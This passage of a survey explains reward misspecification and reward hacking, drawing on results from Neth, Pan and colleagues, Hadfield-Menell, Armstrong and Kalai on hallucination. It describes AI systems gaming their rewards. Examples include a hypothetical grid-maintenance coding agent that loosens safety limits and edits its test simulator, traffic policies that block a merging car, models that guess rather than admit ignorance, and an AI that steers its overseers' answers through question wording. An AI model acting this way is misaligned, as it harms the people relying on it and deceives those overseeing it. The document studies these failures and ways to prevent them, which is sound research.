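Neth's conditions are close to the conclusions they support. To check Actual Balance, a designer has to know how bad the world would be with an omitted attribute at its minimum, which may be hard to judge for an attribute that nobody can measure. The results also concern only the state where optimisation ends, and Neth acknowledges that they do not show how soon the harm begins.

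### Adding attributes up

A proxy can also include every attribute but combine them too simply. Neth mentions a designer who wants αx + βy, does not know the weights, and uses x + y. Because this proxy omits no attribute, he treats it as a different kind, and the theorems above do not cover it. Its cells also differ, since rewarding x alone merges all states with the same x, however much y they contain, while rewarding x + y merges states with the same total, however it is split between x and y.

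The following example compares the two mistakes using Neth's original cost limit and bounds, but the intended reward, x + 4y, and the calculations are not from his paper. In the best state, a little extra spending must add the same value whether it goes to x or to y. The cost of a small increase in x is proportional to 2^x, and the cost of the same increase in y is proportional to 2^y. Because y is worth four times as much, 2^y must be four times 2^x. Spending the whole budget then gives 2^x = 4 and 2^y = 16, or x = 2 and y = 4.

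| Reward | Final state (x, y) | Intended value | Intended value if y can fall to −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 4y (intended) | (2, 4) | 18 | 18 |
| x + y | (3.32, 3.32) | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| y alone | (0, 4.25) | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| x alone | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | −35.7 |

Adding the attributes with equal weights results in a loss of 1.4, while dropping y results in a loss of 13.75. If y can fall to −10, a system rewarded for x alone will lower it that far to gain just 0.07 of x. The lower bound doesn't affect a system rewarded for the sum, because at (3.32, 3.32) trading more y for x would lower the sum.

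But dropping an attribute is sometimes the smaller mistake. Rewarding y alone gives a value of 17.0, slightly more than rewarding the sum. With these costs and bounds, dropping x is better than rewarding the sum once y is worth more than about 3.6 times as much as x. This depends on x being unable to fall below 0. If x could fall to −10, rewarding y alone would give only 7.3.

The sum also does well here because each further unit of an attribute takes more work than the last, so a system that neglects either attribute earns less reward. Suppose instead that an hour of work always produces 2 units of x or 1 unit of y. With ten hours, a system rewarded for x + y puts them all into x and produces a value of 20, when ten hours on y would produce 40. The sum now has the same effect as omitting y, and a larger budget would not correct the mix. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove a general version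 of this for their model, where rewards depend on weighted sums of output attributes. More computing effort scales the output up but does not change which proportions a designer can elicit.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put omission and wrong weights into one formula. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, with diminishing returns on each, and the evaluation covers only some of them. If the designer gives quality i the weight w_i and the evaluation gives it r_i, the agent behaves as if the weight were

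λ r_i + (1 − λ) w_i,

with r_i = 0 for any quality the evaluation leaves out. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's own aims. Wang and Huang prove that a quality outside the evaluation never gets more effort than it should and normally gets less. They present this as an instance of a result that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991, which showed that agents shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. The omitted quality need not fall to its minimum, because the agent still gives it some weight unless λ is 1.

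A quality inside the evaluation can also get too little effort, even when the evaluation overrates it, because all the qualities share a fixed budget. Wang and Huang's statement is therefore not quite right when it says that, if effort is equally productive on every quality, an evaluated quality gets too much effort when r_i is greater than w_i and too little when it is smaller. Suppose three qualities each have an intended weight of 1, λ is 0.5, and the output on each is the square root of the effort. The evaluation gives the first a weight of 4 and the second 1.2, and leaves out the third. The agent then acts on weights of 2.5, 1.1 and 0.5, and splits its effort 81%, 16% and 3%. The second quality should get a third of the effort but gets less than half of that, because the evaluation overrates the first far more. Language-model training often adds several marks together in this way, as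 a later section describes.

### Rewarding every attribute can still end badly

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute the designer cares about. These proxies can differ from the intended reward only in how they trade one attribute against another. Optimising such a proxy leads to the trade-off frontier, the set of states where no attribute can increase unless another decreases.

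The theorem in this part of the paper shows that, if the possible states lie within a bounded region, any point on the frontier is the optimum of some proxy of this kind, including the point the designer likes least. No other possible state matches a frontier point on every attribute, so moving to another state loses some of at least one attribute. A reward that penalises those losses heavily enough, and values the gains little enough, will rank the chosen point above all the others.

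Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that manages a restaurant's ingredient budget and prepares its meals. The agent has accurate figures for the number of meals served and for customer satisfaction, and its reward rises with both. Better ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals. Some such rewards lead the agent to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though every improvement in satisfaction would raise its reward.

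The same thing can happen with the limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 when neither attribute can fall below 0. A reward of 20x + y rises with both attributes, but its maximum is at (4.25, 0), the same point as for a reward of x alone. That is the worst point on the frontier under the intended reward of x + 4y. The small weight on y does help if y can fall to −10. Maximizing 20x + y then lowers y only to about −0.07 and gives an intended value of about 4.0, compared with −35.7 when x alone is rewarded.

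Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist. Estimating how likely training is to produce one would require a probability distribution over proxies, which their model does not include. In the numerical example, the system reaches that corner only if the designer misjudges the relative value of the two attributes by a factor of at least 76. With the constant costs described earlier, the unweighted sum leads to the worst point on the frontier even though it is off by only a factor of four. The risk therefore depends heavily on how costs rise, as well as on how accurate the weights are.

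The paper also considers proxies that must closely match the intended reward but don't have to increase with each attribute. For any required accuracy short of perfect, some proxy meets it on nearly all states but still gives its highest score to the state the designer values least. Cross and colleagues construct such a proxy by adding a narrow spike to the intended reward at that state. They call this function not particularly natural, and expect that the most natural proxies meeting a strict test would be well aligned.

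### Changing the proxy or stopping early

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to prevent the losses in their model. One is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting levels. Then, if the proxy scores the remaining attributes as the intended reward would, any increase in the proxy also increases the intended reward.

The other is to keep changing the proxy. At each stage, the designer works out how much value a little more spending on each attribute would add, and rewards the attributes where it would add the most. With an intended reward of x + 4y, extra spending at (3, 3) adds four times as much value on y as on x. The designer therefore rewards y until the system reaches (2, 4), where extra spending on either attribute adds the same value, and then stops the system. This works only if the system gives up x solely to increase y. If it might destroy large amounts of an omitted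 attribute for a negligible gain, switching it off immediately gives the best available guarantee.

The two methods can also work together. If the designer always rewards the attributes where more of the budget would raise the intended reward the most and the least, and the system holds the rest fixed, the process converges to the best possible state. Neth objects that the designer would have to measure every attribute and know its effect on the intended reward. A designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

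Neth suggests a less demanding approach, watching whether things are getting better or worse overall and stopping when they get worse. Suppose a system starts at (3, 3), with an intended reward of x + 4y and a proxy of x alone. This state uses 16 of a budget of 20, so the system can first put the remaining 4 into x, which raises x to 3.58 and the intended value from 15 to 15.6. After that, the system can only increase x by reducing y, and the intended value falls. A designer who stops the system at that point keeps the gain. Neth notes that in practice the harm may show up late, and it can be hard to tell whether the system or some unrelated event caused it.

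### How much a safe proxy must specify

In these examples, a designer who knew the right weights could write down the intended reward with one or two numbers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the case where the designer's preferences have no such simple structure. They ask how much information about the intended reward a proxy must contain to be safe when used by a system that knows its environment perfectly and finds the best policy for the proxy.

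One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The reward merges a safe grid with one at risk of a major blackout. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to cause this, because it would struggle to get any code change accepted.

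Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between two baselines, V̄ and V₀. V₀ is the best average result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the intended reward. An untrained robot, for example, would probably just fall over. V̄ is the best average result when a fully capable system optimises a reward unrelated to the intended one. Intended rewards run from −1 to 1, and in the settings the researchers have in mind, V̄ is close to 0 and well below V₀.

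Their first theorem says that a proxy that avoids catastrophe must carry at least

D / a bits

of information about the intended reward. Here a is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V† and one with probability V̄ + σ/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the result behind V̄. Roughly speaking, D grows with the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, and 1/a is the number of safe outcomes the proxy must identify, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

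This bound depends heavily on its inputs. With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ/2 = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is easily achievable. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger requirements for a coding agent, suggesting that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But by their own analysis, D reflects the information needed to pick out any safe outcome, not to describe one in full. It reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare.

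The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. The designer fixes the proxy before the system learns about its environment, and the intended reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the system produces them. What the designer values is independent of what is attainable. The rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical one.

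A second theorem relaxes the last assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same intended reward, so merging them is harmless, but rewards are still independent across groups. The same bound applies, except that *a* is now the probability of reaching the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not make the bound much smaller, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If attainability varies within a group, a large group is more likely to contain at least one outcome that the system can reach, and the bound falls.

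Marklund and colleagues' third theorem, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", shows that a proxy with very little information can still be useful if the system optimises it gently. The system starts from the best policies it could choose without any knowledge, and a KL penalty discourages it from moving away from them. However small the limit on information, some proxy within it, optimised at some strength, gives a better average result than V₀, provided the starting policies are not always equally good in practice.

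In the proof, the proxy is a scaled-down copy of the intended reward plus random noise. The noise averages out, so the first small step away from the starting policies raises the intended reward on average. The theorem does not guarantee this for every proxy a designer might use. A coarse reward errs in a consistent direction, so even gentle optimisation can lower the intended reward. For example, suppose the intended reward is x + 4y and a system starts at (3.32, 3.32), where it has already used its whole budget. Raising x then means lowering y, so a reward for x alone lowers the intended reward from the first step.

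## Control tasks: average speed and unforeseen terrain

The examples so far are small enough to solve by hand. In 2022, Pan and colleagues looked for the same errors in simulators where nobody can work out the best policy in advance. They used four: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, blood glucose control for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies, trained policies on each one, and scored those policies on the intended reward.

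### Average speed on a merging road

In the main traffic task, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The learned policy sets the acceleration of some cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The intended reward favours short commutes and little acceleration. One proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars.

Although faster cars arrive sooner, roads with the same average speed can have very different average trip times. Two cars that both drive at 20 metres per second have the same average speed as one driving at 39 and another at 1. Over a kilometre, each car in the first pair takes 50 seconds. In the second pair, one car takes 26 seconds and the other 1,000, an average of 513 seconds.

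The proxy can also give the worse outcome a higher score. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 can travel at 22, and the average speed rises to about 21. A stopped car lowers the average only slightly, but there is no upper limit on how long its journey takes.

Only the larger neural networks learned to block the ramp as the first section described. Smaller ones let the ramp car merge, which slowed the highway slightly.

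Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. As the networks grew, the intended reward fell under five proxies, and under four of them it fell suddenly, at a size where the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Intended reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
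| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

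A proxy marked "No" in the table can still be unsafe. When Pan and colleagues trained a policy for longer on the Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement, the intended reward rose at first and then fell. In the traffic task, letting the policy choose its accelerations more precisely left the proxy score about the same but lowered the intended reward.

The COVID case fits the theory of omitted attributes from the previous section. The policy chooses among five levels of restrictions, and the proxy leaves out their political cost. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before intensive-care units filled up. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but people would have faced tight restrictions while seeing little sign of an epidemic.

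In the glucose case, which measure is the goal and which is the proxy depends on whose goals count. Pan and colleagues based the intended reward on the total cost to a patient with little money, and the proxy on the risk to the patient's health. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the risk but raised the cost. The researchers priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Later work on the same simulator reversed the roles, with health as the goal and cost as the proxy.

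With the shooting penalty in Riverraid, the proxy and the intended reward improved together. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected more points, although some policies exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

Checking whether the proxy correlates with the intended reward would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues ran policies 30 times each and usually found a clear positive correlation, even where training on the proxy did harm. The exception was average speed in the merging task, where the correlation was negative.

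They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more unusual than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71% on policies trained for average speed. The best of these reached 88% on the COVID policies but only 57% on those trained for speed near the merge. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

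### Staying close to a policy that works

Laidlaw and colleagues returned to these simulators with a policy that imitates human drivers. Under that policy, average speed correlates with short commutes. People hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the situations where the proxy fails are missing from the data. The researchers propose training on the proxy while penalising the policy for visiting situations that are rare under the starting policy.

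A short calculation shows why this helps. Rescale the proxy P and the intended reward u so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy, and let r be their correlation. Then

u = r · P + √(1 − r²) · N,

where N is the part of the intended reward that the proxy misses. N averages zero under the starting policy, but a new policy may spend its time where N is very low. How much harm this can do depends on how far the visit counts of the new policy have moved from those of the old one. Laidlaw and colleagues measure that distance with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which grows quickly when a policy often does what used to be rare. They then maximise

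average proxy reward − λ √χ², with λ = σ √(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the original proxy under the starting policy. A perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty.

The KL penalty from the first section usually applies to the probabilities of individual actions, but small changes in actions can add up over a long task. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses actions close to the original policy's, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in visit counts accounts for this drift. Visit counts are harder to compare than action probabilities, so the method trains a second network to estimate how they differ.

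The table gives the intended reward for each kind of training, as the median of five runs. Values closer to zero are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | COVID | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visit counts | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
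| Intended reward itself | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

With the penalty on visit counts, training achieved 84% of the possible improvement in traffic and 86% in glucose, where 100% is the improvement from training on the intended reward. In the COVID task it prevented the collapse but achieved only 11%. These figures are favourable because they use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, which a designer could not identify without measuring the intended reward.

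Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst intended reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. If a policy raises the rescaled proxy by G, its guaranteed change in the intended reward is

r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

For a policy with G = 2 and χ² = 5, the intended reward must rise by at least 1.0 standard deviations if the correlation r is 0.8. If r is 0.3, the intended reward could fall by as much as 0.35 standard deviations, even though the policy and its proxy score are the same. The guarantee covers only situations that the starting policy sometimes visits, and the designer has to estimate r.

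Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still entered situations the starting policy had never visited, because the network comparing visit counts had too little training. Training that network for longer reduced the problem. Their own policies had better worst-case scores and remained competitive on the intended reward. They also tested a version in which they assumed the intended reward was a weighted sum of known features. It performed worse on rewards that used a feature outside that set.

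Another option is to correct the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) collect preferences between the behaviour of the trained policy and that of a reference policy, then use them to learn a correction to add to the proxy. The correction is computed for each step, so it can separate outcomes that the proxy merged. If the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the worse behaviour's score over raising the better one's. On the benchmark tasks of Pan and colleagues, it did at least as well as learning a reward from scratch and needed far fewer comparisons.

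### Terrain the designer never considered

These methods all assume that the policy will operate in the environment where it trained. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) considers a robot that has to reach a target in a new environment. The robot's designer expects only dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. When the robot meets lava, it drives straight through because the reward has no penalty for lava.

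No route on the training maps crossed lava, so ignoring lava merged no outcomes that the designer wanted to keep apart. On the new map, the same features did not distinguish a deadly route from a harmless one. Testing the reward more thoroughly on the training maps would not have revealed this fault.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The reward is a weighted sum of features, w · φ, where φ counts how much of each feature a route contains. The method then has four steps:

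1. Assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well on the training maps. The probability of writing a particular reward is proportional to exp(β × the intended value of the behaviour it produces there). A higher β means a more reliable designer.
2. Apply Bayes' rule. The probability that w holds the intended weights is then proportional to P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w). Here P(w) is the prior probability, φ̃ is the average feature count that the written reward produces on the training maps, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.
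3. Look at the weight on lava. Every training route has a lava count of zero, so changing this weight affects neither the exponential nor Z. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the prior stands.
4. Sample many plausible sets of weights and choose the route whose worst score across the sample is highest.

For example, suppose each cell of dirt has a reward of −1, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. A direct route crosses three cells of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses nine cells of dirt. If lava counts as 0, the direct route scores −3 and the detour −9. Averaging over the three possible weights gives the same scores, so uncertainty alone would not stop the robot from crossing the lava. If the robot plans for the worst case instead, the direct route scores −23 and the robot takes the detour.

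A cautious robot would avoid the unknown cells even if they contained gold, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Worst-case planning also depends on the choice of zero point. If the designer defines the features so that staying still always scores zero, the robot moves only when moving is better under every sampled reward. The researchers compared several zero points, and the average feature counts from the training maps worked best.

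Computing Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. The researchers approximated it either by sampling some of those rewards or by treating the written reward as a set of demonstrations of good behaviour on the training maps.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on small grid maps. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps are 5% lava. The paper compares how often a robot enters lava when it uses the method and when it follows the written reward literally. In the simplest test, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, and the method reliably avoids the lava. In another, two sensors agree on the training maps, but on the test maps one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. The literal robot could head for these lava cells, while the robot using the method prefers a target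 on which both sensors agree.

In harder tests the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each cell and no lava feature. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these measurements, the results were about as good as in the simple tests. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give each lava cell one of these three labels, and there was a good chance that it would label at least one as a target.

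The method works only if its set of possible rewards includes a reasonable approximation of the intended one. It also assumes that designers make independent errors, but real designers may repeat the same kind of mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

### When a familiar feature divides

Lava was new to the robot, but a familiar feature can also stop being a reliable guide. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this "model splintering". A word such as "happiness" describes features that usually occur together, including smiles, contentment and saying that one is happy. In a new setting, these features may no longer occur together. Several rewards that depend on the word can therefore fit all the old data but lead to different behaviour in the new setting.

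*Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong's essay developing the idea, describes an AI that talks to people who then click a button to show whether they are happy with the conversation. In the training data, almost everyone who clicks "happy" also smiles. Whether the AI learns to produce clicks or smiles hardly matters until it meets smiling people who leave without clicking and bored people who click at random. An AI's own actions can also break such a correlation. For example, an AI rewarded for enforcing the law may become powerful enough to influence what the law is.

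Armstrong suggests detecting the problem by listing simple rewards that fit the training data and checking whether one policy can satisfy them all. If one policy can score 0.9 on both clicks and smiles, the choice between them makes little difference. But if a policy can score 1 on either measure alone and no policy averages more than 0.6 across the two, the gap of 0.4 shows that the reward has splintered.

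The AI can then act conservatively, choosing behaviour that scores reasonably well under every candidate reward. It can also ask people about the situations that best distinguish the candidates. But an AI that can predict how people will answer differently worded questions could choose its own reward by choosing the wording. To prevent this, Armstrong would train the AI on examples of honest and manipulative questions. He expects this to fail eventually, once a capable AI can get any answer it wants with questions that pass as honest. The AI would then have to extend the reward using its own judgement, with extra caution. The essay reports no experiments.

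One commenter on the essay agrees with being cautious and asking for advice, but questions treating features as either present or absent. A situation might match a desirable feature 84% and an undesirable one 52%, even if the setting hasn't changed. The commenter suggests giving more weight to the bad aspects and having a separate algorithm, with different aims, choose the questions. Another objection is that no measure of uncertainty will catch every unforeseen danger in time. Armstrong replies that detection is a matter of degree, and that he is more interested in automating what the AI does next.

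### Robots that ask about neglected features

Roboticists have since built systems that ask such questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup upright in every demonstration, but its distance from a nearby laptop varies. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

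In their model, the probability of demonstrating a trajectory is proportional to

exp( Σ β_i θ_i φ_i ),

where φ_i is the amount of feature i, θ_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how much attention the person pays to it. Only the product of β_i and θ_i affects the demonstrations. A feature that the person values but neglects therefore looks the same as one the person does not value.

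The robot compares how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulated ones, where the researchers know which features the demonstrator pursued. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the features it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that take them into account. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features.

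The researchers also asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm. On a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test set, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot's own attempt. Much of the difference came from the learning algorithm, which gave the named feature extra weight in the new demonstrations. Without that weighting, the learned reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

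Demonstrating a neglected feature may be just as hard the second time. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows a person two possible movements and asks which one they prefer. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and assumes irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of movements for which the person's answer should reduce its uncertainty the most.

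Across 20 simulated cases, this method beat the standard way of choosing questions by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, starting from the corrected estimates and telling people which feature to look at each improved the result, and using both worked best. The explanations also reduced people's reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. The researchers gave the system the correct list of neglected features, so they did not test whether it could find them itself.

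Directing attention to a single feature has a drawback, because the answers contain no information about how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined.

Merker and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a cat and a stove. After ten questions, the best-rated movements kept the knife away from both. With the standard method, the knife passed closer to whichever one was neglected in the demonstrations.

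Both systems choose their questions from a list of candidate features, so they cannot ask about lava unless something on the list distinguishes it from safe ground. A listed feature can also be too coarse. In the kitchen, the stove feature measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge while the feature still registered a safe distance.

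## Right-or-wrong grading: admitting ignorance scored as an error

The robots at the end of the previous section could ask a person about a feature they were unsure of. A language model that doesn't know a fact can at least admit it, but the usual grade gives it no credit for doing so. A grader compares the model's answer with a key and awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" does not match the key, so it lands in the same cell as a false answer. (The grade also ignores how the model reached its answer, a problem for the next section.)

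*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods, partly because grading treats an admission of ignorance the same as a wrong answer. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

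### Why guessing beats abstaining

A right-or-wrong grade gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. A model that guesses with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average. Some answer must be right, so at least one guess has a p above zero, and abstaining is never the best choice, however little the model knows. For example, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being a stranger's birthday. A model that guesses 1,000 birthdays will, on average, get two or three right and more than 990 wrong, and still outscore a model that abstains on all of them.

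The same thing happens with real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

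Training on this grade can make "I don't know" much rarer relative to wrong answers, even though both score zero. The first section showed that outputs in the same cell keep their relative probabilities at the ideal optimum with a KL penalty, but that result treats each question separately and assumes the model can make the right answer alone more likely. On an unfamiliar question, the model can only make an attempt more or less likely. Suppose a model abstains on half of a group of obscure questions and gets 20% of its attempts right. Attempts then score 0.2 on average, and abstentions score 0. With β at 0.05, the optimum multiplies the odds of an attempt by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, and abstention falls from 50% to under 2%.

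Developers also use these grades to choose between models, training data and algorithms, so a grade can shape a model without serving as its reward. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the rubric may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains invented details.

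*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) finds that four tests that dominate the leaderboards (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) still give no credit for abstaining. A model that declines to answer loses the mark even when the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong.

Some newer tests instead reward admitting ignorance. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist and counts every response except an abstention as a hallucination. A model that declined to answer everything would score perfectly on those questions. Kalai and colleagues doubt that specialised tests can do much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

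### Errors that begin in pretraining

Models also make things up before any reinforcement learning, and Kalai and colleagues explain this separately. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. The argument links generating text to judging whether a text is valid. Take a mixture of texts, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half of them errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this mixture by accepting the texts to which it gives more than a certain probability. If it sorts badly, it must also generate errors:

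error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ.

V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of real text that those texts make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

V/E is also small for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates. No rule connects a name to a date, so a model cannot tell whether a birthday it has never seen is correct. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contains no falsehoods.

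The grading argument therefore only has to explain why later training fails to remove these errors. Removing them is possible in principle, since a program that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. OpenAI's summary of the research, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

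*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives grading a smaller role. It argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee a baseline rate of hallucination, which grading then amplifies. The two positions are compatible if the baseline applies only to models that attempt an answer, since a model can decline to guess a fact that no amount of training would supply.

Kalai and colleagues infer the influence of benchmarks from the benchmarks' scoring rules, but do not measure how much of today's hallucination is due to that influence. The training experiments described below test a narrower claim about what happens when the grade is used as the reward.

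### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

School exams have long discouraged guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. A model that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L

by answering. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the designer sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

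L = t/(1 − t).

With this penalty, the average score for answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. The table shows what happens to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
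| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. A designer can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

This reward has three cells where the old one had two. It still merges all wrong answers, so a date that is off by a day gets the same penalty as one off by a century. It also has no cell for a hedged answer such as "sometime in autumn". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

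The right value of t depends on the situation. Making up an acronym's expansion does less damage than making up a lift's capacity limit. OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but as Kalai and colleagues note, it does not specify by how much.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

They propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, as many exams do, and call this an "open rubric". When the rule is hidden, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bolder one under others. Stating it lets a single model do best under all of them by adjusting how readily it answers. Under open rubrics, GPT-5-mini becomes more accurate than o4-mini.

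Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, but open rubrics gave developers a reason to adopt it.

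But models do not always respond to a stated penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and allowed them to abstain. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only when a model is more than 99% confident. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and the size of the penalty made almost no difference. The 11 included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-5-mini may have done better because it already tended to abstain, and getting a cautious model to guess could be easier than getting a model that guesses to abstain.

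### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training reward, which is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one. They call the method Reinforced Hesitation. Its threshold is λ/(1 + λ), the same formula as before with λ in place of L.

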